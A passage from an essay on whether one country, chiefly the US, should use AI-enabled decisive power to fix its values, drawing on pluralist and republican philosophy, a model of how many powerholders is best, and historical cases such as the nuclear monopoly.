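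Rawls also concedes that critics may be right that only liberal democracies reliably protect human rights. If so, there are few or no decent societies for his argument to cover.

### Does pluralism lead to liberalism?

A supporter of American dominance could try to argue from pluralism too. If no ranking of goods is right for everyone, people should be free to choose their own, and liberal institutions let them. By spreading these institutions, the US would protect many ways of life instead of imposing one.

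In *The Practice of Liberal Pluralism*, William Galston defends expressive liberty, the freedom to live by your own view of what gives life meaning. It resembles freedom of religion but also covers non-religious beliefs. He thinks the job of politics is to make room for this freedom. According to a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on his earlier book *Liberal Pluralism*, Galston thinks people may choose narrow and unfree lives but may not force others to join them. A strict religious community may therefore run itself by illiberal rules, as long as its members have a real chance to leave.

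George Crowder gives personal autonomy a larger role. He argues that choosing well among goods with no common measure requires people to think for themselves, so a state that takes pluralism seriously should help them develop that ability. Such a state would probably interfere more than Galston's in what a strict community teaches its children. Crowder has also used pluralism to defend a more egalitarian liberalism, most recently in *The Problem of Value Pluralism*.

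If Galston or Crowder is right, pluralism gives everyone a reason to oppose dictatorship. But it doesn't give them a reason to prefer American liberal democracy to Germany's. Even Galston and Crowder disagree about what a liberal state should do.

Other philosophers deny that the argument works at all. *Value pluralism does not support liberalism* says that Galston is wrong. Liberty is itself one of the goods that conflict. If liberty clashes with social harmony, and no ranking of the two is uniquely correct, it is hard to see why every government must put liberty first.

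Robert Talisse thinks any attempt to infer liberalism from value pluralism will fail, partly because it derives a conclusion about what governments ought to do from a fact about values. In *To Infer Liberalism from Value Pluralism*, Ye (2016) replies that Talisse misunderstands practical reasoning and overlooks the negative side of both pluralism and liberalism.

If Talisse is right, his argument also undermines the objection to American dominance. "The US should not impose its ranking" is a conclusion about what a government ought to do, so it doesn't follow from pluralism alone either. The objection needs another premise, such as Estlund's requirement that a justification for ruling people be acceptable to them. Pluralism then only rules out one justification the state might have given, that its ranking is the only reasonable one.

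Talisse himself thinks that some conflicts of value are undecidable *at present*, and that more argument, reflection or information might resolve them. A superintelligence might provide these, in which case a government that had already made its own answers permanent would have acted just before the best evidence arrived.

Martha Nussbaum defends universal standards more directly. In *Women and Human Development* (2000) and later work, she lists ten capabilities that every government should secure for its people up to a minimum level, including bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment. She doesn't think tradition excuses a country for denying them to women. If a society can't secure the minimum of two capabilities at once, she considers this a tragedy and thinks the society should try to prevent such conflicts in future rather than rank one capability above the other.

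This is a good reply to anyone who thinks pluralism protects every local custom. But Nussbaum leaves each country to work out the details, and she uses the same example, speech. She thinks Germany's ban on antisemitic speech suits its history, while a similar ban might be too restrictive in the US. She also separates justifying a standard from enforcing it, and except in grave cases she leaves enforcement to each country's politics. So someone can believe in universal standards without wanting any country to impose them on the world.

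### A dominant state as protector

The US could also use decisive power to keep the world diverse. Robert Nozick describes something similar in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He lists people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and Moses, and doubts that one kind of community could be best for all of them. He therefore proposes a framework in which people can found any community they like and join any that will accept them. Communities may be socialist, religious or very strict. A central authority stops them from attacking each other and protects everyone's right to leave.

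Nozick distinguishes utopians who would force everyone into one kind of community from those who would only persuade them, and his framework allows the second. A dominant America that acted as the central authority in that framework could prevent wars and rescue people trapped in terrible places, while leaving Kazanistan and Singapore alone. A pluralist might well prefer this to a world of many independent states, since many of those states suppress diversity at home.

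People might not be able to rely on Nozick's framework, because the authority enforcing it would have to decide what counts as an attack, and whether a child who has never heard of the outside world really has a right to leave. Pluralists expect reasonable people to disagree about such questions. In a world of several powers, each power would answer them for itself, but under the framework the dominant state's answers would apply to everybody, and nobody could move somewhere they didn't apply.

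Germany offers some encouraging evidence that a much stronger country can accept an ally settling a conflict of values differently. After 1945 the US and its allies controlled the western part of the country completely. The Americans helped to ban Nazi organizations and confiscate Nazi literature, which their own constitution would hardly have allowed at home. West Germany later passed its own laws on incitement while large numbers of American troops were stationed there, and the US did not stop it.

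More recent evidence is less encouraging. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a conference in Munich that free speech was in retreat in Europe, citing German police raids over online comments as one example. That December the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans it accused of pressing American companies to censor people. Two of them led HateAid, a German organization that supports victims of online abuse.

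These measures were mild, and Germany kept its laws. But American policy changed because of an American election in which Germans had no vote. If the US had controlled the AI systems that Germans use, it could have changed the rule itself.

American voters might not know when their government stopped protecting others. Rawls argued that in the coups in Chile, Guatemala and Iran, American officials acted without the public's knowledge, served economic interests, and used national security as an excuse. He blamed flaws in democracies' institutions and didn't think democracies were bound to behave like this. But a framework for the whole world would have to work with the institutions the US actually has.

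Berlin quotes the French liberal Benjamin Constant, who saw the Jacobins replace a king with a tyranny of their own. Constant concluded that how much authority anyone holds matters more than who holds it, because "some weights are too heavy for the human hand".

### What a power of 1850 would have made permanent

Everything so far assumes that the dominant state's ranking is reasonable. The error-correction argument assumes that some of its values will be unreasonable, and history supports that assumption. Suppose one country had gained decisive power in 1850 and used it to make its laws permanent. The table lists four candidate countries, with one practice from each and the year the country ended it.

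| Dominant power in 1850 | Practice it might have made permanent | Year the practice ended |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Slavery | 1865 |
| Russia | Serfdom | 1861 |
| Britain | Death penalty for sex between men (England and Wales) | 1861 |
| China | Execution by slow slicing | 1905 |

All four countries also excluded women from national politics. The US would have been a poor choice even though it already had elections, a free press and a Bill of Rights. It held more than three million people in slavery. Rawls points out that the slave South was not a democracy, even if it thought it was.

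Britain was the strongest of the four and had already freed the slaves in most of its empire. In 1850 its navy entered Brazilian ports to seize slave ships, and within months Brazil passed a law to suppress the trade. This is one of the best examples of a powerful country forcing another to accept a better value. With decisive power, Britain might have ended slavery everywhere decades earlier, which would have made millions of people better off.

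But Britain did not need to make its values permanent to do this. It could force Brazil to stop importing slaves and still change its mind later about votes for women or ruling India. A country can accept the argument from moral change and still use its power against terrible abuses, but the argument counts against making all of the country's current values permanent.

A skeptic could say the argument is circular. We think people in 1850 were wrong because we judge them by our values, and people in 2150 may judge us by theirs without being any wiser. Some changes in values probably aren't improvements. But the case against slavery rested on things that people in 1850 could already understand, including the testimony of former slaves such as Frederick Douglass. And if moral progress doesn't exist, we have no more reason to make today's values permanent than people in 1850 had to make theirs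 permanent.

Berlin thought that any sufficiently rigid standard would eventually meet an unforeseen human development, and that its defenders would then force people to fit the standard. His own tolerance was one such development, since he held that nobody before the eighteenth century could have accepted that a variety of opinions was good in itself. A power that had made its values permanent in 1650 would have shut out pluralism.

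The best argument for permanence is that values can also get worse. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon brought it back in 1802. A permanent ban would have spared many people from slavery. Germany drew a similar lesson from Nazi rule, and its constitution forbids any amendment that would abandon human dignity or democracy.

A country can reasonably do this with a few basic protections. Germany's rule is also less permanent than it sounds. Its constitution allows the German people to replace it with a new one, and Germans can live in other countries in the meantime. The rule lasts because judges, officials and citizens keep accepting it. A worldwide rule enforced by machines could last even if everyone came to think it was wrong, whether it was written in Washington, in Beijing or at the United Nations.

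## How many different value systems should share power

If one country could make its values permanent, it would matter a great deal how many people had a say in choosing them. In a dominant US, those people might be a president and a few advisers, all American citizens, or everyone in the world. Pluralists would want to include many people because they think many rankings of goods are reasonable. But someone who thinks one set of values is best also has a reason to include many people, because nobody knows in advance who holds the best values, and a larger group is more likely to contain someone who does.

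### Deals between people who disagree

The people with the best values might be badly outnumbered, but they could still get much of what they want by making deals. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) gives the example of two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and thinks animals don't matter morally. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they consider important, so both think the deal has made the world better. Ord calls this moral trade, meaning trade that is possible because people's moral views differ.

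Countries do something similar. In 1987 the charity Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, and in return Bolivia protected parts of the Amazon. *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (Pelc, 2025) counts more than 140 such swaps since then. Bolivia could bargain because it owned the forest, but a country that nobody could resist would not have to offer Bolivia anything.

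Before the 2024 presidential election, Pelc also surveyed roughly 4,300 Americans about deals between opponents, such as a Democrat and a Republican each giving money to a non-political cause instead of to their own side. Large majorities were open to such deals, even over abortion. But people with stronger views were less willing, and they worried most about whether the other side would keep its word.

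Future deals could be much bigger. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a scenario in which most people want a pleasant, recognizably human utopia, while a small minority wants as much happiness as possible, wherever it is. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach. Each group would then get nearly everything it wanted. Superintelligent AI might also solve the problem of trust by drawing up contracts nobody could break.

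### The model

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* turns this idea into a simple model, which it credits to the philosopher Will MacAskill. The model divides powerholders (people with a real share of control over how the future goes) into three types.

A few are "bodhisattvas", who want to fill as much of the universe as possible with many kinds of flourishing beings. The model assumes these are the best values. A few others are "rivals", who also want vast resources but for something incompatible, such as keeping space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves. Nearly everyone else is an "easygoer", who would be content with a good life in the Milky Way and doesn't care much about the rest of the universe.

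Suppose the powerholders auction off the resources of space. Easygoers bid up the price of nearby galaxies, so bodhisattvas and rivals buy the distant ones, which stay cheap. Since the distant galaxies contain most of the resources, the fraction of the best possible future that people achieve is roughly B/(B + R), where B is the number of bodhisattvas and R the number of rivals. With three bodhisattvas and one rival, that fraction is about 75%. If there are no bodhisattvas, it is close to zero.

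In Forethought's example, 1 person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and 1 in 10,000 is a rival. The chance that a randomly chosen powerholder is one or the other is then 0.0002, and the chance that a group of *N* powerholders includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − 0.0002)^*N*. When it does, bodhisattvas get half of the distant galaxies on average, because the two types are equally common. The expected value is therefore

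½ × [1 − (1 − 0.0002)^*N*].

The table shows the results, along with the same calculation for a world in which rivals are ten times as common.

| Powerholders | Expected value, 1 rival per 10,000 people | Expected value, 1 rival per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 6% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 9% |

Adding powerholders helps a lot at first, because each one raises the chance that the group includes a bodhisattva. Once the group is almost certain to include some bodhisattvas and rivals, adding more people makes the result more predictable but no better on average.

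OscarD, commenting on *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), pointed out that a small group chosen at random is a worse gamble than a large one only if the first few good people matter more than later ones. Otherwise it is no worse on average, because it is more likely to have no good people but also more likely to have an unusually high proportion of them. MacAskill agreed that this was the argument. In the model, the first few good people matter more because they can buy distant galaxies that hardly anyone else wants. If everyone wanted those galaxies and kept an equal share of them, good people would end up with 0.01% on average, whether there were ten powerholders or ten billion.

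Very rich people could run out of ordinary wants and start to collect galaxies just to own them, as MacAskill and Moorhouse worry. Two groups that both want as much of everything as possible have much less to trade. If 10% of powerholders were rivals and 1 in 10,000 were bodhisattvas, the expected value would never rise above about 0.1%.

### Goods that everyone values slightly

Even rivals might do well if they had some values in common. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) imagines a million people who each own a galaxy. Each person most wants to fill it with simulations of themselves and doesn't value simulations of anyone else. But they all value civilizations of happy people about a thousandth as much as simulations of themselves. If they act separately, they each make copies of themselves. If they all agree to create happy civilizations instead, each person gets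 a million galaxies that are each worth a thousandth as much to them, which is a thousand times better overall.

Suppose each of *N* people has one unit of resources and values a unit spent on the shared good *m* times as much as a unit spent on themselves. Each person gets 1 if they all spend on themselves and *m* × *N* if they all spend on the shared good, so a deal to fund the shared good is worthwhile when *N* is at least 1/*m*. Forethought guesses that *m* is between one in a million and 1, so each tenfold increase in the number of powerholders, up to about a million, makes such deals more likely.

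But everyone would rather let the others contribute. In the example, someone who contributes along with everyone else gets 1,000, while someone who keeps their own galaxy when the others contribute gets almost 1,001. If everyone keeps their own galaxy, they each get 1. Voluntary contracts don't easily solve this. A contract that takes effect only if all million people sign will fail if one person refuses. If it needs only 90% of them, people may hold out in the hope that enough others will sign. Forethought therefore thinks the most promising arrangement is to spread power widely under a government that can tax people to fund what they vote for.

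The result also depends on how people divide their resources between private wants and the shared good. At present, people tend to give a fixed share of their income to good causes, however much good the money would do. If that continued, neither spreading power nor coordinating would make any difference. And if each person's private wants were easy to satisfy, a dictator might spend more on the shared good than a million people would, because only one person's private wants would have to be satisfied first.

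### Arguments among equals, and the danger of one destroyer

The discussion so far has treated powerholders' values as fixed, but people can also change each other's minds. A lone ruler might be surrounded by people and AIs who depend on the ruler and never argue back. Forethought expects most of the benefit of disagreement to come from increasing the number of powerholders from one to somewhere between ten and a hundred, provided they talk to each other and don't all belong to the same faction.

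A larger group might also include someone with a rare but important moral insight that others would accept once they heard a good case for it. Forethought thinks that adding people stops bringing this benefit at about 10,000 powerholders. In a group that size, somebody would probably have asked an AI to make the best case for every known value system and to invent millions of new ones.

None of this would matter if enough reflection led everyone to the same values, since a single ruler could then reach them alone. MacAskill was surprised by how many people believed something like this. Forethought thinks it is unlikely. People now agree that health and wealth are good partly because these help with almost any goal, and the agreement could disappear once technology lets people pursue their ultimate goals directly. In the same way, two people who set out from the same place in slightly different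 directions will be close together after ten meters but far apart after a hundred miles. Even if reflection did lead everyone to the same values, a ruler might have no interest in reflecting.

Disagreement has dangers too. Forethought adds a fourth type to the model, a "destroyer" who would ruin everything given the chance, for instance by setting off a physical catastrophe that spreads through the universe. Suppose one person in a million is a destroyer and could act alone. The chance of including one is 1% in a group of 10,000 but 63% in a group of a million, and the expected value falls from about 43% to 18%. A group of 340 million Americans would almost certainly include hundreds, and the expected value would be practically zero.

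Forethought guesses that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million people are destroyers, which would make the best number of powerholders about 10,000. But it thinks one person is fairly unlikely to be able to do so much damage, because the other powerholders would probably see the danger and take precautions. An ordinary voter couldn't do it either, because the other voters would outvote them.

Threats are a more realistic danger. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice could threaten to torture millions of them unless Bob gives her his resources. Opportunities for such threats increase with the number of groups that have different values, and nobody has a good account of how to prevent them.

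### All Americans, or everyone?

Taking these effects together, Forethought estimates that the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and a million. The United States has about 340 million people, far more than that. Setting destroyers aside, including the rest of the world would hardly change the expected value if power were really spread among Americans.

But if power narrowed to a president and nine officials, the table gives an expected value of 0.1%, one five-hundredth of what all Americans would achieve. By this measure, keeping power spread out inside the US matters far more than sharing it with foreigners.

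In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) make a similar argument as part of their case for a coalition of democracies. Going from one ruler to a hundred million people increases the number of people represented by eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more. They also note that most of those whose interests are at stake, including animals and future people, would have no vote under either arrangement.

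Counting orders of magnitude treats every tenfold increase in the number of people sharing power as equally valuable. On that assumption, going from one ruler to 340 million Americans would provide about 86% of the gain from going from one ruler to the whole world. The remaining 14% is worth having. In Forethought's model, the later increases add almost nothing, so the case for including the rest of the world is even weaker.

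Goods that everyone values slightly give a better reason to include foreigners. But Forethought observes that people may prefer to cooperate with a smaller group that shares more of their values. For example, a nationalist who values the national good 100 times as much as the universal good would rather cooperate with a billion fellow nationalists than with ten billion people from around the world.

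Sharing power with foreigners could change what Americans themselves decide to do. Suppose that only Americans hold power, and that they can all contribute either to American glory or to something that everyone on Earth values. Either project would have 340 million contributors, so Americans would choose glory if they valued it even slightly more. If everyone in the world had equal power, the universal project would have about 24 times as many contributors as American glory. Americans would then choose glory only if they valued it more than about 24 times as much.

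### How far to trust the numbers

Forethought guessed most of the inputs. To estimate how common bodhisattvas are, it multiplied the fraction of people who are committed enough to doing good (0.1–50%), the fraction of those who would reflect in the right way (10–50%), and the fraction of those who start with the right intuitions (1–100%). The result ranges from 1 person in a million to 1 in 4.

The comparison between Americans and the world holds despite this uncertainty. If bodhisattvas and rivals are equally common, 340 million Americans would do about as well as the whole world anywhere in that range. Including everyone would help much only if bodhisattvas were far rarer. At 1 in a billion, for example, it would raise the expected value from about 25% to 50%. The warning about a few officials depends more on how common the two groups are. If a quarter of all people were bodhisattvas and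 another quarter were rivals, ten randomly chosen officials would do about as well as ten million citizens.

But officials are not randomly chosen. People who serve in the same administration tend to think alike, so ten of them might add little more diversity than one or two. People who seek power also probably have worse values than average. Both problems would make a small ruling group worse than it looks in the table.

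Most variation in values is within countries, and one commenter on MacAskill and Hadshar's note thought that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their political opponents at home. But Americans are not a random sample of humanity. The same commenter warned about failures that happen together, and 340 million Americans could all share a blind spot.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that something in American culture stops every American from finding the best values, though not from becoming a rival. The expected value is then 25%, however many Americans share power. If power were spread over many countries, each with its own independent 50% chance of such a blind spot, about half of the potential bodhisattvas would remain alongside all of the rivals. Bodhisattvas would then get 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or about 33%. Including foreigners therefore helps, but the gain is much smaller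 than the loss from handing power to ten officials.

The model also depends on minorities being able to buy what they want, which a vote does not guarantee. If a majority of Americans decided how to use every galaxy, 34,000 bodhisattvas could lose every vote and get nothing. Forethought lists this among the things that could block moral trade, since a majority can ban what it doesn't value even if a minority values it enormously. Elections alone would therefore not secure the 50% in the table. Minorities would also need property or rights that the majority could not take away. The 50% is an illustration rather than a forecast, since MacAskill himself guesses that the future, if humanity survives, will achieve only 5–10% of its potential value on average.

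Forethought thinks the ideal number of powerholders is probably higher than its model implies, for three reasons. The best values might have diminishing returns, in which case many groups with moderate resources would add more than a single group with huge resources. Seizures of power tend to be illegitimate and to put the wrong people in charge. It is also unfair for a few people to rule everyone else, however they use the galaxies' resources.

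The model doesn't include that unfairness. A world where 340 million Americans owned everything and eight billion other people depended on their kindness would score the same 50% as a world where everyone had a share.

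## Power over other peoples

Suppose 340 million Americans owned everything and treated everyone else generously. The other eight billion people might be rich, healthy and left alone, but only as long as Americans allowed it. The republican tradition in political philosophy explains what could be wrong with depending on Americans in this way.

### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit, the best-known living defender of this tradition, likes an example that goes back to ancient Rome. A slave has a gentle, gullible master who lets him do almost anything he wants. As Pettit explained to Mounk in *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, the Romans still considered this man unfree, because he could do only what his master allowed.

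Philosophers now use "domination" to mean being subject to someone else's power to interfere at will, even if that person never uses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* points out that if freedom were only the absence of interference, a slave who got better at managing his master's moods would become freer each time he succeeded. It seems more natural to say he has become better at living without freedom. A prime minister who wins lower tariffs by flattering an American president is in a much milder version of the same position.

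American colonists made this complaint about Britain. In 1766 the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax the colonists hated, but declared that it still had the right to tax them as it wished. Pettit sees Parliament here as a kindly master. Joseph Priestley, an English supporter of the colonists, wrote that a country with the power to take one penny from them "may compel them to pay the last penny they have".

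One objection is that domination is just a complicated name for risk. If the master were certain never to interfere, it is hard to say what the slave would lack. Republican political theorists answer that the slave would still have a master, and that the remedy is to reduce the master's power rather than improve his character. People who find this unconvincing can still worry about the risk. Suppose each American president independently has a 90% chance of using decisive power with restraint. The chance that ten in a row do so is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

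Another objection is that parents have great power over their children, and few people want to end it. But that power ends when the children grow up, and until then parents answer to courts and neighbors. European empires often described the people they ruled as children too, but without saying when they would become independent.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny is sympathetic to republicanism but thinks it misdescribes the complaint, which in his view is about being somebody's inferior. Pettit (2026) defends the republican idea against him in *Domination and Subordination*. The dispute matters less here than in domestic politics, because a country with decisive power would be every other country's superior as well as its potential master.

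### When the master is a state

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes an empire that has unlimited authority over a colony but mostly neglects it. The colony rebels and wins, and its new government passes more laws than the empire did. People face more interference, yet most of us would say the nation has become freer.

An American decisive advantage would put every country in roughly the position of that colony before the rebellion. Brazil could keep its elections, courts and taxes. But when its congress debated a law that would hurt American companies, members would have to consider what Washington would tolerate, even if Washington had made no threat and had no opinion on the law. Pettit's test for freedom among citizens is whether they can look each other in the eye without reason for fear or deference, and Brazilian diplomats could not do this with American ones. On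 this view, even a benign America would wrong Brazilians, because they would govern themselves only with its permission.

Pettit thinks that only states that represent their people have a valid claim against domination by others, so the US could have power over North Korea's government without wronging it. *The Domination of States* (2016) replies that whoever dominates a state also dominates its people, however bad their government is, because the people lose the basic power to set up a different one. It also denies that freeing individuals from a local tyrant can justify dominating their state. A prisoner in a North Korean labor camp might reasonably disagree. She already has no power to set up a government, and a foreign power that released her would leave her with much more freedom, even if it then dominated her country. But she would have a strong claim to be free of that domination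 afterwards.

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant preferred many independent states to one that ruled them all, even though he thought independent states were always close to war. He wrote that nearly every ruler wants lasting peace and hopes to get it by ruling the world. In a supplement to the essay, *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, he warned that a single superior power would end in universal monarchy. He argued that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so this "soulless despotism" would stifle "the seeds of the good" and then collapse into anarchy. He contrasted the peace of despotism, which he called a burial ground of freedom, with a peace that independent states maintain through balance and lively competition.

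Part of Kant's warning may be out of date. Laws weakened with distance in 1795 because a letter took weeks to cross an empire and the emperor couldn't watch his governors. An emperor with AI could watch them all at once. A universal monarchy might then never collapse into the anarchy Kant predicted, and its despotism could be permanent.

Kant also answers people who trust a particular government. Titus and Marcus Aurelius were excellent Roman emperors, but their successors, Domitian and Commodus, were dreadful. Kant concludes that a good ruler doesn't prove that a constitution is good, since a good constitution would have kept Domitian and Commodus out.

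Kant hoped that a powerful and enlightened people would form a republic, and that other states would gradually join it in a league to prevent war. This sounds a little like Amodei's coalition, but Kant's league would leave each member free to govern itself. Kant also opposed using force to change another state's constitution.

### Countries that want a protector

Many countries could answer that the independence Pettit and Kant care about was never available to them. Estonia has about 1.4 million people and borders Russia, and the Soviet Union annexed it in 1940. If the US withdrew, Estonia would still have a master, and possibly a much worse one. Domination comes in degrees, so a small country may be freer under American protection than it would be alone. A supporter of decisive American power could go further and argue that it would free small countries everywhere from their neighbors and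 leave them with one distant master that mostly wants to be left in peace.

This reply is good, and many governments act on it. But it matters whether the protected country has any control over its protector. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return them without a day's notice, however much she begs. Bob has power over Andrea but doesn't dominate her, because he holds the keys on her instructions.

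Countries under American protection have sometimes told American forces to withdraw, and the US has complied. In 1966 France pulled out of NATO's military command and told American troops to leave, which they did the next year. In 1991 the Philippine Senate refused to renew the treaty for American bases, and the US left those too. It could have stayed by force in either country, but the harm from fighting an ally would have far outweighed the value of a base. With decisive power, the US might still leave when asked, but France would have to rely on American goodwill.

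Small countries have also been able to change protectors. Egypt sent Soviet military advisers home in 1972 and had moved to the American side by the end of the decade. If only one country had decisive power, a country in Egypt's position would have nobody else to turn to. So the Estonian argument is a reason to want strong friends, but Estonia should prefer two or three of them to one that nobody can resist.

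### Benevolent hegemony

The best-known case for American supremacy predates the debate about AI. Kristol and Kagan (1996), in *Toward a Neo-Reaganite Foreign Policy*, called for "benevolent global hegemony", meaning leadership by a country with far more influence than any other. They wanted the US to keep its lead "as far into the future as possible".

Their evidence came from the preceding six months. American ships had helped deter China from attacking Taiwan, and 35,000 troops in South Korea had helped deter the North. The US had sent 20,000 soldiers to carry out a peace agreement in the former Yugoslavia, and had prevented a coup in Paraguay almost unnoticed. They thought that America's allies feared its withdrawal more than its dominance. They quoted a Serbian politician who said that satellites of the United States were better off than countries that weren't.

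Kristol and Kagan also argued that a larger American lead makes the world safer, because rivals don't start contests they have no chance of winning. This argument seems to apply even better to decisive power, which would make any contest hopeless. But they wanted the US to do more than keep order. They thought its values and interests were almost always in harmony, and that it should pursue policies meant to eventually change the regimes in Iran, Cuba and China. People in those countries might agree that their regime should change and still not want Washington to choose the next one.

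According to the Cato Institute's account of Kagan's later book, *The World America Made*, he also argued that American power doesn't threaten other countries because America is far away. That distance was some comfort to Europeans who remembered their neighbors' armies. It would be less comforting if American power came from AI, because an ocean doesn't slow down a cyberattack.

The argument for benevolent hegemony assumes that the hegemon will stay benevolent, and Kagan no longer thinks the US has. In a February interview with Michigan Public (2026), the host quoted him as writing that Trump had destroyed the American order in just one year. By March he was calling the US a rogue superpower, and Goddard (2026), in *America Is Now a Rogue Superpower*, quotes his judgment that the war with Iran had left the country weaker and more isolated than at any time since the 1930s. The New York Times'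 *The United States Is No Longer the Leader of the Free World* lists the Iran war, the capture of Venezuela's president, who is now in a Brooklyn jail, and Trump's remark that he would have "the honor of taking Cuba" next.

Supporters of these actions see them as removing two hostile rulers, and many Venezuelans were glad their ruler was gone. Kagan still believes in American leadership and is angry that a president wasted it. But he once expected American hegemony to be safe because of the kind of country the United States was, and by his own account one election changed how the country behaved within a year.

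A milder defense is that the old order was worth having despite its hypocrisy. *Don't Give Up on Global Order* (2026) accepts Canadian prime minister Mark Carney's complaint that the strongest countries exempted themselves from the rules when it suited them. But it stresses that he also acknowledged that American hegemony helped provide open sea lanes, a stable financial system and collective security. It argues that for eighty years the US thought it was in its own interest to make other countries secure, prosperous and free, which no earlier great power had done. *The Predatory Hegemon* (2026) adds that good intentions weren't enough even before Trump. Officials in both parties believed that a liberal order would be good for everyone, but they drove China and Russia together and opened markets in ways that sped up China's rise.

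### Why others accepted American leadership

In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) asks why so many countries accepted this leadership. A state that wins a great war suddenly gains power. It can dominate other states, abandon them, or use its position to build an order they are willing to support. To build that order, it has to convince them that it won't dominate or abandon them.

Between 1944 and 1951 the US accepted limits on its own power by helping to set up the United Nations, the Bretton Woods financial institutions, NATO and a security treaty with Japan. It still tried to bind other countries more tightly than itself. Traub, in *Zero-Sum Nation*, notes that Washington dominated NATO but had only one vote in it, and quotes Ikenberry's remark that more countries "wanted in than wanted out".

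Ikenberry compares the result to a constitution. The losers of an election accept defeat partly because they know the winners can't use their victory to ruin them forever. Constitutional orders, he writes, "limit the returns to power". The Western order protected weak countries in a similar way, and he thinks this explains why Europe and Japan didn't turn against the US after the Soviet collapse left it without an equal.

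Ikenberry argues that the more unequal countries are, the more a leader can offer in return for a settlement it likes, and the more the weaker countries need one. By that logic, a US with superintelligence would be in an ideal position to bind itself, which at first sight is encouraging for supporters of decisive power.

A leading state accepts limits partly because it expects to need them later. If decisive power led it to think its advantage would last forever, it would lose this selfish reason for restraint, although it might still have moral ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that while it leads, the state gets a benefit worth 10 a decade if it dominates and 7 if it follows rules that it shares with others. After it loses its lead, it gets 2 a decade in a world without rules and 6 in a world with them. If it expects to lead for one decade out of three, dominating brings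 10 + 2 + 2 = 14 and following rules brings 7 + 6 + 6 = 19. If it expects to lead for all three, dominating brings 30 and following rules brings 21.

Enforcement is also a problem, as it was for the promise of noninterference Aschenbrenner would offer China. In 1950 other countries could punish the US for breaking its promises by closing American bases, trading elsewhere or siding with Moscow. With decisive power, the US would have nothing to fear from any of this. Mounk recalls that John Stuart Mill wanted to give up the legal rights English husbands had over their wives, but the law gave him no way to do it. His wife had to rely on his word. He probably would have kept it, but she was still in a worse position than a woman whose husband had no such rights.

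American courts and voters could still hold the government to its treaties, provided those checks survived. Ikenberry thinks democracies are better than other states at making lasting commitments, and his interview in Maben (2026), *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*, shows how much he now relies on domestic law. He says a president can't formally leave NATO without Congress but can weaken it from within. He thinks the liberal international order has become more likely to collapse, and that other countries will distrust any future president's promises because they have already seen Trump return. To restore its credibility, the US would need Congress to limit what presidents can do by executive order. These problems exist even while US allies can still retaliate.

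### Four years with the only bomb

The US has had something like a decisive weapon before. From July 1945 to August 1949, it was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it didn't use them to take over the world. Supporters of American power sometimes treat this as proof of the country's good character.

In June 1946 the US offered to give up its atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, beginning with uranium mines. No country would be able to veto the punishment of cheats. The US would dispose of its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union replied that the US should destroy its bombs first. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but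 the plan went no further.

The US offer to give up its atomic bombs was remarkable for a country with a monopoly. But the US would have kept its bombs until everyone else had submitted to inspection, and its scientists would still have known how to build more. Soviet leaders would have had to accept inspection first and trust the Americans to disarm afterward. A country with the only superintelligence would have the same trouble being trusted if it promised to share power once others had disarmed.

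Some influential people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" America would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. The government did neither, and in September 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, Truman publicly called preventive war a weapon of dictators.

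American principles probably contributed to this restraint, but so did military limits. The US had about nine bombs in the summer of 1946 and about fifty in the summer of 1948, while the Soviet army was in the middle of Germany. A preventive war would have been long and terrible, and the US might have lost most of Europe. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, Truman supplied the city by air instead of fighting. The monopoly is therefore evidence of how the US behaved when it could attack only at the risk of heavy losses. It is much weaker evidence of how the US would behave if it could attack with almost no losses.

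The nuclear monopoly also gave the US less influence than one might expect. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Roggeveen observes that being first mattered enormously during the Second World War, but coming second or third mattered much less in the Cold War. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe while only the US had the bomb.

### Interventions and imposed governments

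A better test might be what the US did after 1991, when it was the only superpower and could use force abroad without risking war with another. *Introducing the Military Intervention Project* (2022), by Sidita Kushi and Monica Toft, counts almost 400 American military interventions from 1776 to 2019, including threats and displays of force as well as its use. Half of them fell between 1950 and 2019, and more than a quarter came after the Cold War. Those shares imply roughly 100 interventions from 1950 to 1990, or about 2.4 a year, and at least as many from 1991 to 2019, or about 3.4 a year.

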